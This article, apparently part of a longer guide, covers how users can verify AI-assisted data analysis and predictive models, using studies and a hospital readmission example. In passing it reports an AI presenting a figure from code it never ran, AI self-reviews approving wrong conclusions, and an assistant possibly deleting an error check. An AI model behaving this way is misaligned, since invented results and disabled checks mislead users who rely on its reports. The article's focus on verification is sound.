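People who choose their own checks often choose quick ones. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from researchers who program, mostly at American universities. Each researcher described a recent task and how they decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. They reported running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, inspecting the output in 22.5%, and reading the code in 19.4%. They mentioned using their knowledge of the subject or their intuition in only 11.1%, and asking another person to review the work in 2%.

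These figures probably understate how much people check, because respondents may have left out steps that seemed obvious. But the respondents had a median of six years' programming experience, and only a fifth of their accounts include reading the code. One researcher admitted reading less of it as a project became more complicated.

Running the code came up in 24 of the 55 accounts of statistical work, including machine learning, and inspecting the output came up in 18. In seven accounts, running the code was the only check. One researcher used a much more informative test, trying the code on a small dataset for which the correct regression result was already known.

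O'Brien and colleagues also asked the researchers how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output. This confidence was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). Confidence is therefore weak evidence of careful checking. Similarly, most students in the sycophancy experiment noticed nothing wrong with the agreeable chatbot.

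*Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among 18 interviewees who make data visualisations. Eight looked for visible errors, five spot-checked individual values, four ran the code and two read through it. One practitioner said the most common problem was code that runs but groups the data incorrectly or uses an unsuitable default, with results that "usually look very fine at first glance".

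### Why a clean run and a plausible score prove little

A clean run tells the user almost nothing, because a data-analysis assistant keeps repairing its code until the errors stop.

A plausible score is only slightly better evidence. Someone adding up invoices usually has a rough idea of the total, but few people know in advance whether hospital returns are predictable with an AUROC of 0.65 or 0.85. Leakage also tends to push the score in the direction the user hopes for. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The study was later retracted because its feature-selection method was prone to leakage.

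An invented example shows how much each kind of check is worth. Suppose 30% of the models that assistants build for a hospital have a serious hidden flaw. If a share s of sound models and a share f of flawed models pass a check, the chance that a model is flawed after passing is

0.3 × f / (0.3 × f + 0.7 × s).

The table applies each check separately:

| Check | Sound models that pass | Flawed models that pass | Chance of a flaw after passing |
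|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs without an error | 99% | 99% | 30% |
| The score looks plausible | 90% | 80% | 28% |
| A doctor finds no column filled in after the outcome | 95% | 40% | 15% |

The percentages are guesses, but whatever their true values, a check is useful only if flawed models fail it much more often than sound ones do. The doctor's check does well by this standard because it directly targets a common flaw, and it requires no programming.

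### What subject knowledge can catch

Knowing where the data came from can reveal mistakes that aren't visible in the code. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives the example of a prominent paper on predicting high blood pressure. One of the model's features was whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. A programmer might see an ordinary column of zeros and ones, but a doctor would know that patients usually start taking these drugs after the diagnosis.

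*Don't Push the Button!* (2024) explains that even a patient's ID number is a leak if the way it was assigned depends on the patient's condition, and is otherwise harmless. For example, a hospital's cancer clinic might give its patients numbers that start with 9. The hospital's staff may know this, but the assistant can't be sure of it from the file.

Experts can also confirm that an assistant is right. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. One scientist agreed when the tool flagged an image channel as unreliable, because they knew the antibody for that channel hadn't worked. Another suspected a mistake, compared the output with the original image and an earlier analysis, and concluded that the tool had been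 right.

All ten scientists checked the work by looking at images, and all ten said they would not trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and the code. But getting a useful view could be difficult. One scientist waited 24 minutes after the first failed attempt for the tissue images to open properly in a separate viewer.

The same scientist then noticed that some of the cells looked unusually large and put this down to the tissue: "Okay, these are just big cells." They looked large because Claude had chosen an unsuitable method for finding the cells' boundaries. Knowing the subject had helped the scientist find a believable explanation for a technical error. Hugie and colleagues also cite a study of 28 pathology experts, who gave more weight to an AI's inaccurate estimates when these agreed with their own initial mistakes.

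Users can check a model trained on a spreadsheet of patients against a few real cases they know well, since there is no picture to compare it with. A nurse could look at the ten patients with the highest predicted risk and judge whether those predictions make sense. This can expose an absurd model, but it can't show how often a believable one will be wrong.

### Reading a feature-importance chart

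Subject experts can do more with a feature-importance chart, which shows them which columns to question first. One common method, permutation importance, works like this:

1. The code scores the trained model on held-out rows, and gets an AUROC of 0.90, for example.
2. It shuffles one column, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and scores the model again.
3. If the AUROC falls to 0.65, that column has an importance of 0.25.
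4. It restores the column and repeats the process for the others.

In the stroke file with planted errors, the column for survival three months after the stroke would probably be the strongest predictor by a wide margin. A doctor would see at once that nobody can know this before the stroke. Someone who lacked medical knowledge or didn't know what the column meant might be pleased to see such a strong predictor.

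But if the doctor removes that column and the assistant retrains the model, BMI will probably rank highest, because only stroke patients have missing BMI values. Obesity is a known risk factor for stroke, so the chart looks sensible and may reassure the doctor more than it would a layperson. The chart shows that the model relies on the BMI column, but not that it uses the missing values. To find that out, the doctor would have to ask how the predicted risk changes with BMI and what happens when BMI is missing.

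Leaks can also be spread over several columns. If a file contains both the date and the ward of a patient's second stay, the model can still identify everyone who returned when only one of those columns is shuffled, so both may look unimportant. Other leaks are too obscure to stand out, like the corneal-injury code in the model of hospital deaths. A doctor should therefore check the full list of columns as well as the top of the chart.

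Some charts use SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes a way to check whether SHAP suits a dataset. The user, or an assistant, trains a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. If this simpler model is about as accurate as the model being explained, SHAP values are generally trustworthy. If it is much less accurate, the model being explained probably depends on combinations of features that SHAP may not represent well.

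Even then, the chart describes only one model. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different ways of training these additive models can produce contradictory patterns with equal accuracy. If one model suggests that risk rises with age after 80 and an equally accurate one suggests that it falls, the data don't show which is right.

Professionals misread these charts too. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists overtrusted explanation tools. It adds that people tend to take SHAP charts at face value and to accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe.

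Users can probably judge a result better if they know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested this with 200 people, who used explanations to judge whether image-recognition models were reliable. The researchers told only one of two groups that the models might be relying on misleading signals. As the title suggests, explanations may not reveal a problem the user has no reason to suspect. For a hospital manager, "Which of these columns would be blank on the day of discharge?" is a more useful question than "Does this chart look right?"

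### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

Assistants also explain their work in words, which should help users reject bad advice but can also make that advice more persuasive. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that earlier research found that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) shows how this can happen. Participants made a choice, saw what an AI suggested and why, and could then change their minds. The table shows how often they switched after reading a text explanation for a suggestion that differed from their choice.

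| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The explanations persuaded the inexperienced group almost equally well whether the AI was right or wrong, so they did very little to help these people tell good suggestions from bad ones. The experienced group did better with text. Bar charts may look more objective, but they misled this group into switching to the AI's answer 59.0% of the time when it was wrong.

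*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a newer experiment, in which explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Explanations did not significantly change how often participants overrode wrong advice (40.0% without them, 37.7% with them). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

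Explanations like these can improve decisions without improving anyone's judgement. If the advice is right 90% of the time, accepting correct advice more often adds about four good decisions per hundred (0.9 × 4.7), while overriding wrong advice slightly less often loses about 0.2 (0.1 × 2.3). If the advice is usually wrong, the benefit shrinks or disappears. A user deciding whether to trust a model doesn't know how often the advice is right.

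Explanations seem to work better when people can compare them with evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one participant said they trusted the AI less if its decision contradicted the evidence it had been given. Hugie and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking them is worth the effort. A user can easily compare "I removed 15 patients who had no blood test" with the file and ask who those patients were, but "I cleaned the data and used a robust model" gives them nothing to check.

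Most of these experiments tested advice on individual decisions, so they don't show how often explanations mislead people about a predictive model. The problem may be worse with a model because people don't get immediate feedback. A manager who accepts a flawed prediction of 30-day returns has to wait at least a month to find out.

Recognising a likely error also doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. The training helped them predict when the model would fail, but it didn't make their answers more accurate when they worked with it. Perhaps they knew not to trust an answer but couldn't work out the right one. The hospital manager sometimes has an easier task. If a column is filled in only after patients return, the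 manager can ask the assistant to remove it and retrain the predictive model, without knowing how to code.

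## Which safeguards help?

Many silent mistakes begin with an assumption the user never sees, such as what a blank cell means. One remedy is to redesign the interface so that users can see and correct these assumptions.

### Editable assumptions and steps

For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues first watched 15 people who regularly analysed data use ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Each person had one of four tasks, and four people had to train an explainable model that predicted heart disease.

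The participants wrote 301 prompts. They used 106 to try to change what ChatGPT was doing, including 36 that corrected an assumption it had made, and another 57 to help check its work. The average reply contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and participants lost track of the assumptions that had built up over a long chat. Some asked ChatGPT to undo the last step or start over.

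The researchers then built two alternatives to chat, called Stepwise and Phasewise. Stepwise divides the task into small steps and, for each one, lists its assumptions before writing the code. Phasewise lists the assumptions for every relevant column at the start, then gives a plan, then the code. Users can edit all of this. For comparison, the researchers also built a chat version that shows its assumptions as text users can't edit.

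Eighteen people who could write Python used the three systems to answer questions about data, such as which five Nivea products had the highest ratings. The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI always got them wrong without help, and told participants to find the mistakes.

People felt significantly more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with chat, and found it easier to check and correct the AI, but they were no more successful. In 31 of the 108 task runs, participants said they had finished when the result still contained an error. This happened 13 times with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly everyone got the right answer in the end, partly because the experimenter then pointed out the remaining error, help that a user at work would not have.

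Letting users edit the assistant's assumptions may encourage them to think critically. One participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But users who feel in control may also feel more confident in a wrong answer.

Participants relied heavily on reading code to check the results, but some useful parts of the interface didn't require it. One person saw in a column summary that some television dramas had the genre "Unknown", which the AI should have excluded. Participants also made 82 queries in a side panel, mostly to understand the data, without cluttering the main conversation. Users of an ordinary chat product can imitate both features by asking the assistant to list its assumptions about each column before it writes any code, and by asking their own questions about the file in a second chat.

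### Warnings about suspicious steps

In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate interface with people building predictive models. Their system, also called MUSE, is an AI agent that monitors another agent's work. It describes each stage at five levels of detail, from a title to the code. It also attaches warnings to suspicious steps and offers a choice of fixes.

The 15 participants came from fields such as finance, physics and education. Each built two models for tasks such as predicting food delivery times or which telephone customers would cancel. Five people saw only the agent's raw log. Another five had a simpler tool with summaries and the same kind of warnings, but had to work out the fixes themselves. The remaining five used MUSE. The experimenters counted a run as successful if the final code prepared the data properly and trained and evaluated a suitable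 model correctly.

| | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Successful runs by non-experts | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings resolved | none shown | about 4 of 39 | about 14 of 36 |

The six experts, who had more than five years of computer science training or experience developing agents, succeeded every time. The non-experts mostly failed with the raw log but mostly succeeded with either of the other tools. With so few participants, the results are only suggestive, but they are encouraging for users who can't read code. The simpler tool seems to provide most of the benefit.

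People using the simpler tool succeeded in nine of ten runs while leaving about 35 of their 39 warnings unresolved, so many of the warnings probably concerned minor problems. The most common type (56%) concerned assumptions about the structure or meaning of the data that the agent had not verified. Yet people requested only two revisions in response to warnings about meaning, compared with seven for validation warnings, which came with an obvious fix. This is unfortunate because a shop owner or nurse often knows better than the agent what a column means. People might respond more often to a direct question, such as "Does a blank here mean that nobody ordered the test?"

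### Guidance before any code exists

Detjen and colleagues tested whether a guide could help beginners plan a model. They gave 18 mostly technically trained people the stroke-prediction task, along with an excerpt and a summary of the file with planted flaws. Participants arranged ready-made steps into a workflow and answered six questions about methods, such as how to split the data and which metric to use. For the first half-hour they could use any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then spent about half an hour revising their answers with mlguide, a tool that ranks methods using evidence from the literature.

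After people used the guide, their average workflow score rose from 5.67 to 7.78 points, and those with more experience improved more. They were better at including the right steps and putting them in order, but no better at choosing the right metric. Their scores on the questions about methods did not improve significantly.

All participants used the guide second, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time and a second look at the task. They also didn't train a model, so a better plan might not have led to a better model.

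Software can prevent some well-known mistakes, not just advise users against them. Detjen and colleagues' no-code tool for training models splits the data before it fills gaps or converts categories, which prevents leakage from those steps even if the user has never heard of leakage. In a second experiment, the same participants found the no-code tool more enjoyable than Colab with its AI features turned off, but no less work. The experiment did not measure whether they made fewer methodological mistakes with the tool.

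### Translating the code into plain language

A chatbot's summary of its code can leave out an important step. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, tried to avoid this by translating Python into structured English, mostly with fixed rules. A language model then compares the translation with the user's request and generates questions about lines that may not match. The researchers examined 394 bugs in AI-written programs and found that a reader could recognise 82% to 83% of them from the translation alone.

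Eight people, half of them with little programming experience, tried this system and three alternatives. They rated it best for finding problems and understanding the code. Most of the other evidence comes from simulated users, which were language models that, unlike real users, had access to the correct program. With their help, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

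Long programs also lead the system to ask many questions. With GPT-5.4, it averaged 86 per task on a set of finance problems. It also struggled on those problems with errors that take specialist knowledge to recognize, such as using information from the future. A user could confirm that every line does what they asked and still have a model with data leakage.

### Asking an AI to review the work

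Asking the assistant to check its own answer is much easier. In September 2026, KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* described a trial of this with GPT-5.6. The trial used questions about the data rather than model training, but the same kinds of mistake can spoil a predictive model.

One file listed 40 orders placed by 21 January. ChatGPT reported that shipping was getting faster, because the average time had fallen from 3.2 days for first-week orders to 1.0 day for third-week orders. But 7 of the 10 third-week orders had not arrived yet, so that week's average included only the fastest. The tester pasted this answer into a new session with the same file and asked ChatGPT to verify every number for a presentation to executives. ChatGPT corrected the total number of orders from 50 to 40 and counted the 18 undelivered orders correctly, but still approved the backwards conclusion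 about speed.

Another review made the answer worse. ChatGPT had first said that height barely mattered for winning Olympic medals, and neither that answer nor the review mentioned that 226 of the 352 rows had no recorded height. The review ran no code, gave an average height that no consistent grouping of the rows produces, and concluded that taller athletes seemed to win more.

A different version of GPT-5.6, run without time pressure, identified the problem with the shipping trend unprompted. More effort on the original analysis may therefore help more than a quick review afterwards, but a trial with three small files is not enough to establish this.

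Users should also check that the code ran. In one reply in the trial, ChatGPT showed code it had never run and reported sales of "$3.68M", when the total in the file was 3,675.49 with no currency. Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis* (2025) warns that AI tools often, but not always, answer questions about data by running a calculation. If a number in the reply doesn't appear in the code's output, the assistant may have made it up.

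A specific question may work better than a general request to verify everything. Varga had asked the six models that found the flaw in the gesture study to look for data leakage and to examine how the researchers had evaluated their system. However, Varga tested only one paper, and it was flawed. A model that reported leakage in every paper would have done just as well, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

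Asking a second company's model to check the work helps only if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose each model misses 30% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given flaw 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they tend to miss the same flaws, the figure could be as high as 30%. AI models learn from much of the same public code, so the real figure is probably in between.

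### Automatic tests and false alarms

Automatic tests always apply the same rules, but they can reject good work. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, measured how often this happens with AI-written programs that simulate electricity grids. They checked only programs with correct numerical answers, and found that some had not carried out the requested analysis. For example, a program could specify a simplified calculation with a setting that the software ignored, so the full calculation ran instead and happened to give a similar number.

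Five automatic tests checked each program, including whether it had changed the grid as requested and used the right type of calculation. Engineers then reviewed the results. Leaving out cases in which the question itself was faulty, the outcome for 572 programs was:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Had not done the requested analysis | 129 | 14 |
| Sound | 170 | 259 |

The tests caught 90% of the bad programs but also flagged 40% of the sound ones. If a program passed, the chance that it was bad fell from 25% to 5%. If it failed, it was still more likely to be sound than bad. An engineer can sort out the flagged programs, but a user who can't read code can't tell which alarms are false. Asking the assistant to fix every flagged problem is also risky, since agents sometimes damage correct work when told there is an error. The tests also compared each program with a correct one,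 which someone analysing a new file would not have.

Simple checks with exact answers should cause fewer false alarms. A user can ask the assistant to add code that stops with an error message if any patient appears in both the training and test sets, or if a cleaning step removes rows. Both mistakes would otherwise be silent. The assistant might respond to the error by removing the check, so the user should also ask it to print the row counts and the number of shared patients at the end.

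### Five checks that require no code

In an account published by UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, an instructor asked ChatGPT for a random forest to predict COVID test results. ChatGPT produced one immediately, but the instructor couldn't validate it the usual way, by going through the code with a workshop group.

The five checks below avoid this problem by testing the model from the outside. They need a spreadsheet program and some knowledge of where the data came from. In the example, a hospital has records of 1,000 discharged patients, 100 of whom returned within 30 days.

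**The manager can withhold rows before uploading.** To do this, the manager removes duplicates, gives each patient a random number, sorts by it, and moves the last 200 patients to a second file. All of a patient's rows get the same number so that they stay together. The manager keeps a private copy of these 200 patients' outcomes and deletes the outcomes from the second file. Once the model is final, the manager uploads the second file, asks for a probability for each row, and compares the predictions with the real outcomes in the spreadsheet.

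If the manager scores predictions on the withheld rows only once, the score is fair however many models the assistant tried. This check also exposes bugs in the assistant's scoring. If only 170 predictions come back for 200 patients, the code has probably dropped people with blank cells. But the withheld rows share the file's flaws, so the check can't expose a column that staff fill in after the outcome.

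The score will also be imprecise. About 20 of the 200 patients will have returned, and if the model finds 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset, but the user then has to trust the assistant to do it properly.

**Comparing the model with simple baselines shows how much it adds.** Predicting that nobody will return is 90% accurate here, so a model with 91% accuracy has achieved very little. A rule that staff could apply without a model is harder to beat. If the hospital has time to phone 40 of the 200 withheld patients, choosing them at random would reach about 4 of the 20 who return. If choosing those with the most admissions last year reaches 11 and using the model reaches 12, the hospital doesn't need the model. For daily sales, a good baseline is the figure from the same day of the previous week.

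Comparing a model's score with a baseline reveals scores that look high only because the outcome is rare. It doesn't detect leakage, because leakage raises the model's score further above the baseline.

**Someone checks when each column is recorded.** The manager asks the assistant to list every column the final model uses, including any the assistant created. For each one, someone who knows the records notes when staff fill it in, whether anyone changes it later, and what a blank means. The assistant then removes every column that would not be available on the day of discharge and retrains the model.

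This check would catch both leaking columns planted in the stroke file and the corneal-injury code that helped predict hospital deaths. It can miss columns that look safe but whose values staff later overwrite, such as a patient's current address or care plan. It also does not show how the code split the rows.

To **shuffle the target**, the manager copies the outcome column to a blank sheet, puts random numbers next to it, sorts both columns by the random numbers, and pastes the outcomes back into a copy of the training file. Each patient now has a random patient's outcome. The manager uploads this copy in the same chat and asks the assistant to rerun exactly the same code, from cleaning to scoring.

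Nothing in the file can now genuinely predict the outcome, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. Accuracy should be no better than about 90%, the score for predicting that nobody returns. How close the AUROC should be depends on the number of test patients who returned (n₁) and who did not (n₀). Its standard error is approximately

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)).

Suppose the assistant tests the model on 160 of the 800 patients in the uploaded data, and 16 of those 160 returned. The standard error of the AUROC is then 0.076, so a single shuffle will usually give an AUROC between 0.35 and 0.65. The average of 20 shuffles should be between about 0.47 and 0.53. The assistant can run the 20 shuffles in a loop.

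If a model trained on shuffled outcomes scores well above 0.5, something is wrong with the procedure. The assistant may have scored the model on its own training data, used the target to prepare columns before the split, or kept the best of many test scores. But a score near 0.5 doesn't mean the original model is sound. Shuffling also breaks the link between the outcome and a column that staff fill in too late, so a model that relies on such a column will also score near 0.5. For the same reason, the check misses patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

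To test the model on later data, the manager first downloads it and its code, since the sandbox will expire. For the next few months, staff save each patient's details as they stand at discharge and record the model's prediction, but don't act on it. If they phoned the high-risk patients, some might not return, and the model would look worse than it is. Thirty days after each discharge, staff compare the prediction with the outcome.

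The most informative check is to run the model on new patients and compare its predictions with what happens later, because any column that staff fill in afterwards is still blank when the model makes its prediction. This also shows whether the model stays accurate when the patients or the forms change. The probabilities are easy to test too. If they add up to 45 for a group of 300 patients but only 30 return, the model overestimates the risk by 50%.

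The main drawback of testing a model on new patients is the wait. A common rule of thumb is to collect at least 100 cases with the outcome. A hospital that discharges 70 patients a week, 10% of whom return within 30 days, would need about 14 weeks of discharges and then another 30 days to see whether the last patients return. Withholding the most recent months of the existing file is quicker, but it can't catch columns that were filled in after the prediction would have been made.

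The table shows which errors each check would normally reveal.

| Error | Withheld rows | Baseline | Column dates | Shuffled target | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best of many test scores | yes | no | no | if the rerun repeats the search | yes |
| Using the target to prepare data before the split | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Column recorded after the outcome | no | no | yes | no | yes |
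| Same patient in training and test sets | if all of a patient's rows stay together | no | no | no | yes, with new patients |
| High accuracy only because the outcome is rare | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Changes over time | if the latest rows are withheld | no | no | no | yes |
| Wrong target | no | no | no | no | no |

These five checks are based on how the errors arise. The experiments described above tested other tools, so they don't show how reliably people without coding skills would carry out the checks. For anyone who won't do all five, asking about column dates is a good place to start because it takes perhaps an hour and targets the most damaging kind of leak.

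### When to involve an expert

None of the checks would detect that the hospital's "returned within 30 days" column includes planned chemotherapy sessions. A doctor or records clerk might notice this immediately. Someone who knows the subject should review the target before the assistant trains a model.

A shop that uses a model to decide which customers to email can probably manage without a statistician, because a bad model will do little more than waste some emails. The hospital needs one because a wrong prediction could affect someone's treatment, and the same applies to decisions about loans or jobs. A statistician is also worth consulting if the file contains only a few dozen cases of the outcome, if its rows are linked in complicated ways, or if the user wants to know what causes the outcome rather than predict it.

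The statistician will need the code, a description of every column, and a list of every version the user and the assistant tried, including the abandoned ones. Without that list, nobody can tell how much of the final score is due to luck.

Anyone who develops or tests a model for use with patients should also follow TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting checklist published in 2024. It lists what researchers should report, including where the data came from, how and when they measured the outcome and each predictor, how many patients had the outcome, and how they dealt with missing values. They should also report how accurate the predicted probabilities are and whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients. For other machine-learning research, the REFORMS standards mentioned earlier serve a similar purpose.

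A reporting standard requires researchers to disclose facts that let other people find a model's faults, although researchers can complete the checklist for a bad model. An assistant can draft the answers, but someone then needs to check each one against the code and the records. In the clinical study of ChatGPT, even the human authors credited the tool with validation steps that their Methods section doesn't support. If nobody can establish when staff record an important predictor, the hospital should leave it out or delay using the model.
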